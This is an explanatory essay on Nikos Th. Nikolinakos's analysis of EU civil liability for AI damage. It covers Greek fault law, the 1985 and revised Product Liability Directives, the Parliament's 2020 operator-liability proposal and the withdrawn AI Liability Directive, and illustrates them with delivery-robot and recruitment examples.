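# Nikos Th. Nikolinakos on Civil Liability for AI in the European Union

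## Nikolinakos and the problem of proving harm by AI

Nikos Th. Nikolinakos is a Greek technology and competition lawyer who has written two long books on how the European Union deals with artificial intelligence. The second is about civil liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, rather than criminal punishment or a regulator's fine. If a driverless van runs into a cyclist, civil liability law determines whether the cyclist gets compensation, who pays it, and what she has to prove first.

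The EU debate centres on three texts. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have made operators of AI systems liable. In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their claims, but formally withdrew it in October 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the only one of the three to become law. A regulation applies directly across the EU, while each member state has to write a directive into its own law. The AI Act, also from 2024, sets safety and transparency duties for AI but no rules for compensating victims.

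Nikolinakos runs the Athens law firm Nikolinakos & Partners. According to *Nikos Th Nikolinakos*, his profile in the lawyers' directory The Legal 500, he studied law in Athens and Edinburgh, and before founding the firm he advised the Greek telecoms regulator and was general counsel to a telecoms operator. The firm litigates product liability cases and defends online platforms against claims over digital harms. The Legal 500 lists Vodafone, Airbnb and Meta among the firm's key clients. His argument dwells on the troubles of victims, although his clients are more likely to be defendants.

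Nikolinakos (2023), in *EU Policy and Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Related Technologies*, covered EU policy up to the drafts of the AI Act. None of the book's eight chapters is devoted to liability, but one section discusses the Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, and another discusses the risks to rights, safety and liability in the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI.

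A year later, Nikolinakos published *Adapting the EU Civil Liability Regime to the Digital Age* (2024), a three-part book of more than 600 pages devoted to liability. Part 1 covers EU policy from 2015 to 2018. Part 2 covers the Commission's first assessments of the existing law and the Parliament's 2020 proposal. Part 3 covers the Commission's 2021 impact assessment and the public consultation that followed, then the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive. The publisher's description and the chapter list outline the book's argument. The detail on Greek law comes from the practice guides that Nikolinakos and his firm write for international legal directories.

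### Fault, strict liability and the burden of proof

Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that the defendant acted wrongly, that harm occurred and that the wrong caused it. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if everyone took proper care. The burden of proof determines which party must prove a disputed fact and loses if it stays unproved. It can matter a great deal in AI cases, because a judge who cannot find out why a machine failed must still decide the case, and in an ordinary fault claim must decide it against the victim.

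Greek tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs outside any contract, is fault-based. Article 914 of the Civil Code obliges a person who unlawfully and culpably harms another to pay for the damage, and Article 932 adds money for pain and suffering. The firm sets out five conditions for such a claim in Chambers' *TMT 2024* (2024), a guide to technology law:

- human behaviour;
- illegal action;
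- fault;
- damage;
- a causal link between the behaviour and the damage.

The first condition matters here because a machine's movement is not human behaviour. The claimant has to identify something a person did or failed to do that led to that movement.

Product liability is the main exception to the fault rule. The 1985 Directive (85/374/EEC) made producers strictly liable across the EU for harm from defective products, and Greece implemented it through its consumer protection law, Law 2251/1994. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective when it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

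### The delivery robot

Suppose a courier firm in Athens uses a robot to deliver parcels. A week after an update to its navigation software, the robot hits a pedestrian. She has €60,000 in medical costs and lost earnings, and €400 of damage to her private phone. The robot came onto the market before 9 December 2026, so the 1985 Directive still governs it. (Leave aside special traffic laws, which might or might not reach a robot of this kind.)

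If she can prove fault, she can recover the most under Greek tort law, the full €60,400 plus compensation for pain and suffering. She can easily prove damage with her hospital bills, payslips and broken phone. To meet the other conditions, she has to find a person who did something wrong. It might be someone at the courier firm who skipped maintenance or sent the robot down a crowded street, or an engineer who released the update without enough testing. From what she saw on the pavement, she cannot tell which of these happened, if any did.

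Nikolinakos starts from the view that the member states' fault rules are ill-suited to claims over AI, because victims must prove fault and causation, and AI's autonomy and opacity make both hard to prove. An autonomous system may do something that nobody instructed or foresaw, which makes it unclear what human act would count as careless. Opacity, or the "black box" effect, means that a person who sees a system's inputs and outputs may still be unable to explain how one led to the other.

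Opacity hurts claimants most when they have to prove causation. To blame the update, the pedestrian has to show that the robot would have stopped with last week's software. Testing that would require both versions of the code, the sensor records from the moment of the crash and an expert to compare how the two versions respond. The companies hold the code and the records, and she would have to pay the expert before she knew whether she had a case.

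Some cases will be easier than this. Nikolinakos, Kouvelou and Spyropoulos (2025), in *TMT 2025*, report that Greece permits driverless vehicles only in research pilots, with the municipal council's approval, on specific routes, at no more than 30 km/h and under the supervision of a legally designated driver. If a court put the delivery robot in that category, a courier firm that ignored the limits would have acted illegally, and the court could examine the supervisor's attention in the ordinary way. She would still have to connect the breach to the collision, because a robot moving at walking pace on an unapproved street, with a supervisor watching, might have hit her anyway.

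Her other option is to claim under the 1985 Directive, but Nikolinakos identifies a separate set of problems with it, nearly all of which apply to the robot. Strict liability does not cover certain products, economic actors and types of damage in the digital economy. Defect and causation are often hard to prove for complex products, and claims are subject to restrictive limits and thresholds.

The Directive covers movable goods and electricity. The robot is clearly a movable good, and the software installed in it at the factory counts as part of it. Software supplied separately may not be covered. The Legal 500's 2026 guide to Greek technology law notes that the Greek definition of a product still does not expressly include stand-alone software. If an outside company wrote the update and sent it over the internet, that company can argue that it never made a product.

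The Directive also makes only a few parties liable: the manufacturer of the finished product or of a component, anyone who sells the product under their own brand, the importer into the EU and, where nobody can identify the producer, the supplier. A courier firm that only uses the robot is none of these, so it is not liable under the Directive.

That leaves the robot's manufacturer, which has a strong defence on these facts. Under Article 7 of the Directive, a producer escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation. The robot left the factory with older software, so if the update introduced the fault, the manufacturer can argue that the robot was sound when sold. The drafters in 1985 had in mind goods that only wear out after they leave the producer, and the defence makes sense for such goods, toasters for example.

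If she overcomes all these obstacles, the Directive covers her €60,000, because it compensates personal injury. It does not cover the €400 damage to her phone, because Article 9 allows claims for damage to private property only above a threshold of €500. She could still claim the €400 under Article 914, but she would again have to prove fault, and nobody would pay a software expert to recover the cost of a phone screen. Two other limits do not affect her claim but may affect other victims. The right to sue a producer expires ten years after the product entered circulation, and a member state may cap a producer's total liability for death and injury from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million.

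Nikolinakos concludes that both bodies of law need adapting, and the robot example supports him, though each needs a different change. Better access to evidence would help the fault claim a lot but the product claim much less. Even if the pedestrian proved beyond doubt that the update caused the crash, that proof would give the manufacturer its defence. Only new definitions of product, producer and the relevant moment can fix this problem.

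### Whether existing law already copes

CCIA Europe, the European office of a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission in the public consultation that the civil liability framework already worked well. It called the 1985 Directive technology-neutral because it covers every unsafe product, including those with embedded software. It saw no real-world evidence that the framework prevented consumers from getting compensation for damage caused by digital products, or that the burden of proof put them at a disadvantage. It warned that reversing that burden could invite frivolous and fraudulent claims. AmCham EU's *Civil liability* (2022), which spoke for American companies in Europe, also urged the Commission to make no legislative changes on liability for AI.

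The case for reform rests more on reasoning about what victims would face than on a record of victims who lost. Greece has no such record. The firm's August 2025 guide to Greek AI law, published by The Legal 500, says that no Greek court had yet clarified how liability rules apply to AI. But the lack of cases is weak support for CCIA Europe too, because many injured people will never sue if proof is as hard and costly as Nikolinakos holds. There could be no cases because the law works well and few people get hurt, or because lawyers are turning victims away. Telling these apart would require a survey of injured people or insurers' files on dropped claims.

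The two sides agree more about the scope of the Directive than they seem to. CCIA Europe asked the Commission not to extend "product" to stand-alone software and AI systems, not to apply strict liability to software updates, and not to add psychological harm to the damage that victims can claim. It would have no reason to ask for the definition to stay as it is unless the definition left something out. The trade association thinks the gaps are good policy. It said that strict liability for updates would discourage companies from maintaining their software, and that psychological harm is hard to predict and measure. The worry about incentives is fair, and legislators have to weigh it, but it does not help the pedestrian, because an update may have made a safe robot dangerous and the Directive may hold nobody responsible for it.

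Nikolinakos's book finds the current law of non-contractual liability ill-suited to damage by AI, but an earlier statement by his own firm seems to contradict this. In February 2024, some months before the book appeared, the firm wrote in the Chambers guide that the same law can "so far" be applied to such damage.

The guide and the book are mostly consistent. Article 914 clearly applies to the delivery robot, but the pedestrian may well lose under it. The guide describes fault and the causal link as particularly challenging to establish when an autonomous system does the damage, which is also the book's point. Nikolinakos and colleagues repeated in 2025 that autonomous systems complicate the attribution of fault. The guide and the book do differ in emphasis. The guide places the serious trouble in the future, as systems learn from their surroundings, become less predictable and make it ever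 harder to find the natural person at fault, while the book's description treats the mismatch as already present. For a robot with ordinary navigation software and good logs, the guide's milder version may be nearer the truth.

By August 2025 the firm was leaning further towards strict liability. In that year's Legal 500 guide, it says the strict regime for producers is "best suited" to AI systems, provided that they qualify as products under Greek law, because the cause of a defect in a complex autonomous system is so hard to prove. That condition matters a great deal, as the robot's update shows. Strict liability also removes only part of the difficulty. The pedestrian no longer has to identify the careless engineer, but she must still show that the robot was less safe than people may expect and that this, rather than her own step off the kerb, led to the collision.

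Until the law changes, the firm advises businesses working with AI in Greece to settle liability for these systems by contract and to buy insurance. The courier firm and the robot's manufacturer can agree in a contract who bears the cost of a bad update. Even between themselves, however, they cannot exclude liability for wilful misconduct or gross negligence in advance, because the Civil Code makes such agreements void, as Nikolinakos, Kouvelou and Spyropoulos (2023) explain in *Greece TMT*. Greek IT providers typically carry general civil liability insurance, which can extend to AI systems.

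This is sound advice for the companies it addresses. But the pedestrian is not a party to the contract, so it determines only which company pays if she wins. Liability insurance ensures that there is money to pay her, but the insurer normally owes nothing until its customer is liable, and she needs the same proof as before to establish that.

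## Strict liability for operators: the Parliament's 2020 proposal

Under the European Parliament's 2020 proposal, the pedestrian would have had much less to prove. Firms like the courier would have been liable because they run the machine, in some cases even if no one had been careless. Nikolinakos devotes a chapter of his 2024 book to the proposal.

The European Parliament cannot initiate EU legislation, but it can ask the Commission to propose a law. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution the Parliament adopted on 20 October, makes such a request and annexes a draft regulation of 15 articles. The resolution passed by a large majority, as The Nomad Today reported, but the draft regulation never had legal force.

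Parliament focused on operators, the people who put AI systems to use around strangers. It did not want to rebuild liability law. It expected a revised 1985 Directive to keep covering producers, and it thought national fault rules were mostly adequate for hackers, since hacking is plainly wrongful. It also saw no need to give AI systems legal personality.

### Frontend and backend operators

The draft distinguishes two kinds of operator. A frontend operator exercises some control over a risk connected with the AI system and benefits from its operation. The courier firm is clearly a frontend operator, because it decides where the robot goes and earns money from the deliveries. A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support. A company that maintains the robot's navigation software month after month would probably qualify, while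 a contractor who wrote a single patch would not.

Operators of the same system are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them. The operators then divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk.

### Systems on the high-risk list

Under Article 4, the operator of a high-risk AI system is strictly liable for the harm the system causes. The operator cannot escape liability by showing that it took care or by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The only general defence is force majeure, an overwhelming outside event such as an earthquake. An annex was to list every high-risk system, but it was blank when the Parliament adopted the text. The Commission was to review the annex at least every six months.

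Frontend operators of listed systems would have to insure their operations up to the draft's compensation limits, and backend operators would have to insure their services. Existing compulsory cover, such as motor insurance, would count if it was high enough.

The limits are €2 million for death or personal injury and €1 million for damage to property. The lower limit also applies to "significant immaterial harm", which counts only if it leads to a verifiable economic loss. All the victims of one accident share these amounts. If a driverless bus injured ten people and each lost €400,000, they would divide €2 million between them and recover half their losses.

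Under the proposal, a claim for death or injury would expire 30 years after the harm. A property claim would expire ten years after the damage or 30 years after the operation that caused it, whichever comes first.

If the annex had included delivery robots, the pedestrian would have to prove her losses, that the courier firm was operating the robot, and that the robot's movement caused the injury. A witness and her hospital records might be enough. She would not need to examine the software or find out whether the update was to blame. If she had stepped off the kerb without looking, the court would reduce her compensation, and both sides could use the robot's data to argue about whether she was at fault.

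She would recover her €60,000 and the €400 for her phone. The draft's provisional €500 threshold for property damage applies only to victims who also have a contractual claim against the operator, and she has no contract with the courier firm. She would probably get nothing under the draft for pain and suffering, because immaterial harm without economic loss does not count. It is unclear whether she could claim that separately under Greek law, because the draft preserves claims under contract, product liability and several other bodies of law but does not list general tort law among them.

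Someone would still have to find out what the update did, but the businesses would dispute that among themselves, with better access to the code than she had. After compensating her in full, the courier firm could seek a contribution from the software company as a fellow operator, or sue the robot's producer under the 1985 Directive.

### Systems off the list

Article 8 covers every other AI system. Liability depends on fault, but the court presumes that the operator was at fault, and the operator has to prove otherwise. It can do so in two ways. It can show that someone activated the system without its knowledge although it had taken all reasonable precautions. Or it can show that it did all of the following:

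- chose a suitable system for the task;
- put it into operation properly;
- monitored it;
- kept it reliable by regularly installing all available updates.

The operator must also pay for harm that a hacker causes by interfering with the system, if the hacker cannot be traced or has no money. If the victim or the operator asks for information, the producer must provide as much as the importance of the claim warrants.

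If the robot is not on the list, the pedestrian must still prove her losses, the operator's identity and the robot's part in the collision. She does not have to identify a careless employee. But the courier firm now has a defence, and it will probably win if it ran the robot properly. It must prove, among other things, that it installed the updates. The draft's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that a court should presume that an operator maintained the system properly if it installed every update from the producer. Installing the update that made the robot dangerous would therefore help the firm defend itself.

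If nobody was monitoring the robot, the firm would lose this defence. This seems to follow from the wording of Article 8 even if no supervisor could have stopped the robot in time, because the operator must have taken all four steps.

She could also sue the software company as a backend operator, and the court would presume that it was at fault too. But the four steps suit the company badly because they describe a business that selects and uses an AI system, and none of them concerns testing an update before release. A judge would have to decide what "putting the system duly into operation" means for a company that only writes the code.

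If she won, national law would set the amount of compensation and the time limit, so she could also claim for pain and suffering under Article 932 of the Greek Civil Code. Victims of unlisted robots would have a harder case than victims of listed ones but might recover more.

### Should the operator pay?

The Parliament compared the operator to the owner of a car, who controls a source of danger and benefits from it. An injured passer-by has usually not agreed to the risk and has no contract with anyone involved. The operator is often the first business she can identify.

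There is also a practical argument. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, points out that a business that keeps paying for similar accidents, unlike an individual with a modest loss, can combine its claims in one action against the manufacturer, and can insure itself and spread the premium across its prices.

The argument from control is weaker for the courier firm than for a car owner with worn brakes, because the firm cannot inspect the navigation code. The European Commission noted in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) that strict liability encourages safety only where the liable person has affordable ways to prevent harm. The courier firm has some, such as using quieter routes, lowering speeds or changing supplier. For a fault hidden in an update, though, the better reason to hold the firm liable is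 that it profits from the deliveries and can then seek to recover the money from the software company.

The definition of high risk drew criticism. The draft defines it as a significant potential to cause harm at random and beyond what people can reasonably expect. The significance depends on the severity and likelihood of harm, the system's autonomy and the way people use it. The delivery robot moves autonomously among strangers, but at walking pace it will rarely kill anyone. With a list, judges don't have to make that assessment, but victims of new devices have to wait because an addition takes effect only six months after the Commission adopts it.

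The Parliament saw this problem, and its resolution calls for strict liability where a system the Commission has not yet assessed causes repeated serious incidents. If the Commission then listed the system, the listing would apply from the first proven incident. The draft's articles contain no such rule. Under that rule, an operator could be strictly liable for an accident it had no duty to insure against at the time.

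Bertolini thinks an explicit list could have given more certainty than the AI Act's definition of high risk, and objects more to the category for AI systems not on the list. The term "AI system" is so broad that it could include a smart toothbrush, so a special rule for that category might gradually displace much of national tort law.

The overlap with producers' liability is a more serious flaw. If an outside company wrote the robot's update, it may not be a producer under the 1985 Directive, so the draft would treat it as a backend operator. But if the robot's manufacturer wrote the same update, the claim would fall under the Directive because of Article 11, and the manufacturer can then argue that the robot was sound when it left the factory. The manufacturer would be in a better position than the outside company for doing the same thing. Article 3 leaves some room for a different reading,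 since it excludes backend operators only where the Directive already covers their liability.

Bertolini also argues that too many parties could count as operators. For an automated car, they might include the manufacturer, the mechanic, the network provider and the provider of a connected road system. On his reading, an operator is liable only if the risk it controlled caused the accident. The victim would then still have to work out which risk that was, or sue every operator. Article 4 does not obviously require this, since it makes the operator liable for "any harm or damage" that the system causes. But if operators are liable for any such harm, each has to insure against every accident, including those it could not have prevented, and several operators pay premiums for the same risk.

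### The Commission's three options

The Commission agreed with the Parliament about the problem. In its public consultation of 2021–2022, 167 of 227 respondents thought that victims could find it hard to prove fault, defect or causation when an AI system is opaque and complex. Among businesses, 35 of 85 agreed and 24 disagreed, so CCIA Europe did not represent business as a whole when it denied that consumers were at a disadvantage.

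Respondents were more divided over remedies. Of 86 businesses, 54 opposed shifting the burden of proof and 21 supported it. Of 88 citizens, 68 wanted fully harmonised strict liability, meaning the same rule in every member state. Businesses objected most to strict liability as a minimum standard that individual states could exceed, which 59 of 84 opposed, while 35 of 84 opposed full harmonisation. Respondents to such consultations choose to take part, so the figures reflect the positions of interested groups better than public opinion.

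The European Commission compared three options:

- making it easier for victims to prove fault claims, through disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions;
- doing that and also making professional operators of certain AI systems strictly liable, possibly with compulsory insurance;
- easing proof now and deciding on strict liability after a later review.

The European Commission had already discarded strict liability for all AI systems as disproportionate, and doubted that insurers could cover it. The directive it proposed in September 2022 made fault claims easier to prove and did not include strict liability.

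Cost does not explain that choice well. The Commission estimated that easier proof would add between €200 and €1,600 to a business's cost of defending a claim. Strict liability for selected systems would raise annual insurance premiums across the EU by 25% (€8.89 million to €26.82 million), or by 35% (€12.44 million to €37.57 million) if insurance were compulsory. These figures imply existing premiums of only about €36 million to €107 million, so they must refer to a small AI-related part of the liability insurance market. They rest on assumptions about products that hardly existed, but they give little support to the fear that a narrow strict liability rule would deter innovation. The Commission's own economic study expected the savings from clearer law to exceed the compliance costs.

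Timing mattered more. Officials thought it too early to define the dangerous systems precisely, because most were not yet on the market. Without a precise definition, a business could not know for certain whether it had to buy insurance before it started operating. Officials also could not tell whether making proof easier would be enough by itself, and insurers wanted accident data first. These are decent reasons to wait, but they apply less to driverless vehicles. Bertolini notes that Germany had allowed these on public roads in defined areas, with no driver inside, since July 2021.

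The Commission also rejected the Parliament's presumption of fault for systems not on the list. It considered a reversed burden of proof a bigger departure from national law than a narrower presumption, and doubted that the reversal was politically feasible. It cited opposition from businesses, although it wrote in the same document that their interest in preserving compensation gaps "should not define public policy".

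It objected in principle that victims of AI would be better protected than victims of other technologies. That depends on which technology AI is compared with. Almost all member states already have strict liability for cars, as the European Commission itself observed, so a pedestrian hit by a courier's van can often rely on that rule. If the courier replaces the van with a robot that no such rule covers, a pedestrian hit by the robot is worse off, and strict liability for the robot would only restore the protection she had against the van.

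### The 2025 study for the legal affairs committee

On 24 July 2025, the Parliament published Bertolini's study, which revived the idea. In the abstract, he recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single responsible operator. The victim would know whom to sue, and that operator could then recover its losses from others in the supply chain. The study gives his own opinion and does not commit the Parliament.

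Bertolini's detailed proposals are more complicated than the abstract. To match the AI Act, he ultimately prefers to hold both the provider, who markets the system under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally, liable for their own professional activities. He expects little overlap, because the facts of the accident should show whose product or service was involved. For the robot, that points to the courier firm, which was using it when it hit the pedestrian.

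He would also drop the compensation caps, since €2 million is far too much for a smart-home device and far too little for a driverless car accident with several victims. He would keep force majeure as a defence and consider another for cases where the victim was totally reckless. His second choice is a rule of presumed fault modelled on the Parliament's Article 8, but only for high-risk systems.

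Bertolini takes the category of high risk from the AI Act, so the pedestrian might still fall outside the strict rule. He concedes that the Act's test leaves real uncertainty, and that two similar industrial robots, both using AI to avoid obstacles, may face different certification requirements. He therefore wants an official procedure to confirm each system's classification, so that judges do not have to decide it after an accident.

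He proposed introducing strict liability by rewriting the AI Liability Directive or replacing it with a regulation. The Commission formally withdrew the directive less than three months later.

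## Help with proof in fault claims: the proposed AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have left the pedestrian's claim under ordinary Greek fault law but made it easier to prove. The Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022, together with its revision of the 1985 Directive. In the text that the Council of the EU published, two articles contain nearly all the help for victims. Article 3 would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence, and Article 4 would have let them presume one of the causal links between a company's mistake and the victim's harm.

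The proposal created no new ground of liability. A victim still needed a claim under national law or some other EU law, and national law determined what counted as fault, which kinds of damage qualified for compensation and how much to award. Member states could keep rules that favoured victims more, such as strict liability. An insurer that had paid the victim and taken over the claim could also use the new rules, as could a body suing on behalf of a group.

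### Article 3: getting the evidence

The AI Act requires the makers and professional users of high-risk AI systems to keep documents and logs, but it gives injured people no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposed directive offered injured people access through a court, but only for high-risk systems, because the Commission did not want to make other companies keep records that the AI Act does not require.

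Before suing anyone, a victim could ask a court to order the disclosure of evidence. She first had to request it from the system's provider, a business with the same duties as a provider, or the professional user, and be refused. She then had to give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. Once she had sued, she could also seek evidence from a company that was not a defendant, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. The court could also order companies to preserve evidence, such as sensor records that a robot would otherwise overwrite.

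An order could cover only what was necessary and proportionate to support the claim. The court had to take trade secrets into account, and it could protect them by limiting who saw the documents, attended the hearing or read the transcript.

If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if the pedestrian sued the robot's manufacturer and it ignored an order to disclose its tests of the update, the court would treat the testing as inadequate unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. The presumption would not apply if a defendant refused a private request or, on the wording of Article 3, if it disobeyed an order that the victim obtained before she sued.

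### Article 4: two causal links

When an AI system causes harm, its output comes between the human mistake and the injury. With a robot, the output is its movement or its failure to stop. A claimant therefore has to prove two causal links. She has to show that the fault led to the output, for example that careless testing made the robot keep moving. She also has to show that the output caused the damage, in this case that the robot's movement injured her. Article 4 let the court presume the first link, but the claimant still had to prove the second.

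The court could make the presumption only if all of these conditions held:

- the victim had proved that the defendant breached a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage, or the court had presumed the breach under Article 3;
- it was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output;
- the victim had proved that the output caused the damage.

The recitals give examples of these conditions. A business that ignored safety instructions could face the presumption, but a provider that failed to file documents with an authority could not, because filing documents does not directly protect anyone from physical injury. If a business had a duty to keep a system within a certain area and an accident happened outside it, the breach would be reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output.

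Article 4 was stricter about what counted as fault by the provider of a high-risk system. The victim had to prove a breach of one of the AI Act's duties on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction and recall. A professional user could be at fault for failing to use or monitor the system as instructed, for feeding it irrelevant data, or for breaching other duties under national or EU law. The presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link, which gave companies a reason to keep good logs and share them.

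For other AI systems, the court could presume the causal link only if it considered the link excessively difficult for the victim to prove. People using AI privately faced the presumption only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

Any defendant could rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

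### The delivery robot

Suppose the courier firm sent the robot down a street that the manufacturer's instructions ruled out as too crowded. The pedestrian can prove this from the instructions and the place of the accident. The rule exists to protect people like her, and sending a robot into a crowd is reasonably likely to affect how it moves. A witness and the pedestrian's hospital records show that the movement injured her.

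The court could then have presumed that the breach led the robot to move as it did. Under existing law she has to prove this, and the firm can argue that the robot might have hit her on a permitted street too. Under Article 4 the firm would have had to prove its argument. If the robot was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if she persuaded the judge that proving the link was excessively difficult. She would have had a good chance of doing so, because proving the link would have meant explaining how the navigation software responded to a crowded street.

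The proposal would have helped her less if the update was to blame. If the manufacturer wrote the update and the robot is high-risk, she could have obtained the test records, but she would probably have needed an expert to show from them that the robot fell short of the AI Act's standard of accuracy or robustness. If the expert succeeded, she would not have had to compare the old software with the new. The manufacturer, which holds both versions, would have had to do that to rebut the presumption. It could not have avoided liability by showing that the robot was sound when it left the factory, because that defence applies only to product claims.

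If the robot were not high-risk, she could not have used Article 3 to get the test records. Without them, she might never have proved that the testing was careless, and she would have needed that proof before she could rely on Article 4. If the manufacturer had tested the update properly and it had failed anyway, nobody would have been at fault, and she would have lost whether or not the robot was high-risk.

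A claim about poor supervision would have faced a different problem. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, points out that a human overseer usually acts after the system has produced its output. If the courier firm's supervisor was asleep, the firm could have argued that the robot would have decided to move forward anyway. The pedestrian would then have had to prove that an alert supervisor would have stopped the robot in time. A court might have answered that a robot produces new outputs many times a second and that braking changes the later ones, but the proposal's wording did not settle this.

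The Commission did not close the gap when it updated the proposal to match the final AI Act. The new version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), listed failure to monitor a system as a separate fault by professional users. But it still presumed only the link between the fault and the system's output, so a company that failed to monitor could use the same argument.

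### The rejected job applicant

Suppose a 56-year-old accountant applies for a job and the employer's recruitment system rejects him within a minute. The provider trained the system mostly on applicants under 40, and the system wrongly gave him a low score. His only loss is the salary he might have earned. The revised Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so he depends on other law.

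The AI Liability Directive proposed by the Commission could only have helped claimants prove their claims. The right to damages had to come from national law or from other EU law, such as the rules against discrimination. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, therefore overstated the proposal's effect when it described it as giving people a right to damages over discriminatory recruitment software.

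Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could have asked the employer and the provider for evidence and gone to court if they refused. But he would first have had to make his claim plausible, and he may know only that he was qualified and someone else got the job. Hacker notes that claimants under EU discrimination law already struggle to produce enough facts to shift the burden of proof. Hacker would have required only evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement, with a stricter test for competitors who might be seeking trade secrets.

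If the applicant had obtained the training data and proved that it fell below the AI Act's standard, the court could have presumed that the poor data led to his low score. He would still have had to prove that the score caused his loss. Hacker expects this link from output to damage to be the easiest part of most claims, as it is for the pedestrian, but it may be the hardest part of the applicant's. If 80 people applied for one job, a fair score might have got him only an interview. National law would have determined whether losing that chance counted as damage.

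It was also unclear whether the presumption applied to discrimination. Article 4 covered fault-based claims, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that employers can be liable for discrimination without fault. The Commission seems to have treated discrimination as a kind of fault, and Hacker wanted the directive to cover it expressly. He thought the disclosure rule in Article 3 would have covered strict liability claims anyway, but this is hard to reconcile with Article 1, which limited disclosure to fault-based claims too.

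If a recruiter looked at an AI system's score before rejecting an applicant, the case might have fallen outside the directive. Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage is no harder to trace to a person than damage in cases where no AI is involved. Hacker objects that people often approve a machine's recommendation without much thought, and that the AI Act itself requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Read literally, the exclusion could have removed many of the cases the directive was meant to cover.

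A court could have narrowed the exclusion. In its 2023 *Schufa* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone suggests applying the same reasoning to recital 15. On that view, the recruiter's involvement would not have excluded the claim if the score had largely determined the rejection. The argument is sensible, but *Schufa* concerned data protection law, and the applicant would have had to find out how much the recruiter had relied on the score.

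### Criticisms and replies

Hacker called the Commission's approach "half-hearted", mainly because the victim still had to prove fault in most cases. A court could presume fault only after a defendant had disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, and a sensible defendant would hand over the documents. These would be technical files written for engineers and regulators, so the victim would have to pay an expert before knowing whether they helped. Article 3 also covered only evidence at the company's disposal. A company that had unlawfully failed to keep logs might have had nothing to disclose, and Hacker wanted the rule to include evidence the company should have had.

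The Commission replied that fully reversing the burden of proof might discourage businesses from offering or using AI. This is a fair answer for the courier firm's choice of street, which an outsider can check, but a weaker one for the update, because the pedestrian needs an expert even to recognise the mistake.

Hacker himself proposes strict liability for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as autonomous vehicles. For high-risk systems that rank people and inevitably disappoint some of them, he would let courts presume both fault and causation. The pedestrian would benefit most, provided the law classed delivery robots as high-risk. A recruitment provider would avoid strict liability, which might come close to requiring it to pay every unsuccessful applicant.

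Critics also objected that the directive would have left national laws fragmented. The same crash could still have led to different results in Athens and Berlin, because each country would have kept its own rules on fault, causation and damage. Courts might also have disagreed about when a claim was "plausible" or proof "excessively difficult". Hacker preferred a single regulation with uniform rules. The Commission answered that its narrow rules would fit into any national system, and warned that states would otherwise legislate separately. The AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned plans to clarify liability. Despite the large differences that would have remained, the directive would have given every victim the same minimum help.

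In *AI Liability*, a paper for the German think tank cep, Kullas and Harta (2024) doubt that the EU had the power to adopt the directive. The Commission relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market. The Commission argued that companies could not predict or insure their liability in other member states, and that this hindered cross-border trade. Kullas and Harta accept that the EU may act before national laws diverge. But they argue that rules of proof do not stop anyone selling an AI product abroad, and that such rules affect a company's profits, not its production costs. On their reading of the case law, a difference in profits alone does not distort competition enough to justify using Article 114.

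The distinction between profits and costs is less clear for insured companies. If easier proof leads to more successful claims in one country, premiums there may rise, and premiums are a business cost. Whether the effect would be large enough is uncertain, and the Court of Justice never had to decide.

Kullas and Harta considered the presumption in Article 4 appropriate for opaque systems. They were more critical of Article 3. They thought the EU should not force every member state to allow disclosure before a lawsuit, and that the defendant should have the same right to request evidence as the victim. The courier firm, for instance, might want the pedestrian's phone records to show that she was typing when she stepped off the kerb. EU law on competition damages already lets both sides request evidence, so legislators could have given defendants this right without abandoning the directive.

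### The withdrawal

The Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet, suspended their discussions until they had adopted the AI Act. Work then resumed, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's public history of the file. A study for the Parliament in September 2024 recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on liability for software in general. Axel Voss, the German member who had also led the 2020 resolution, was in charge of the file and planned a draft report for June 2025 and a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026.

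The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal on 11 February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. LexisNexis reported that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told reporters the proposals on the list had been stuck, sometimes for years, and that he seriously doubted they would progress in 2025. Much of this proposal's delay came from the decision to wait for the AI Act. The Polish government, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, still wanted to continue with it.

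The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. Frattone thinks American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Opposition in the Parliament supports her second point. In May 2025 its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and urged the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it.

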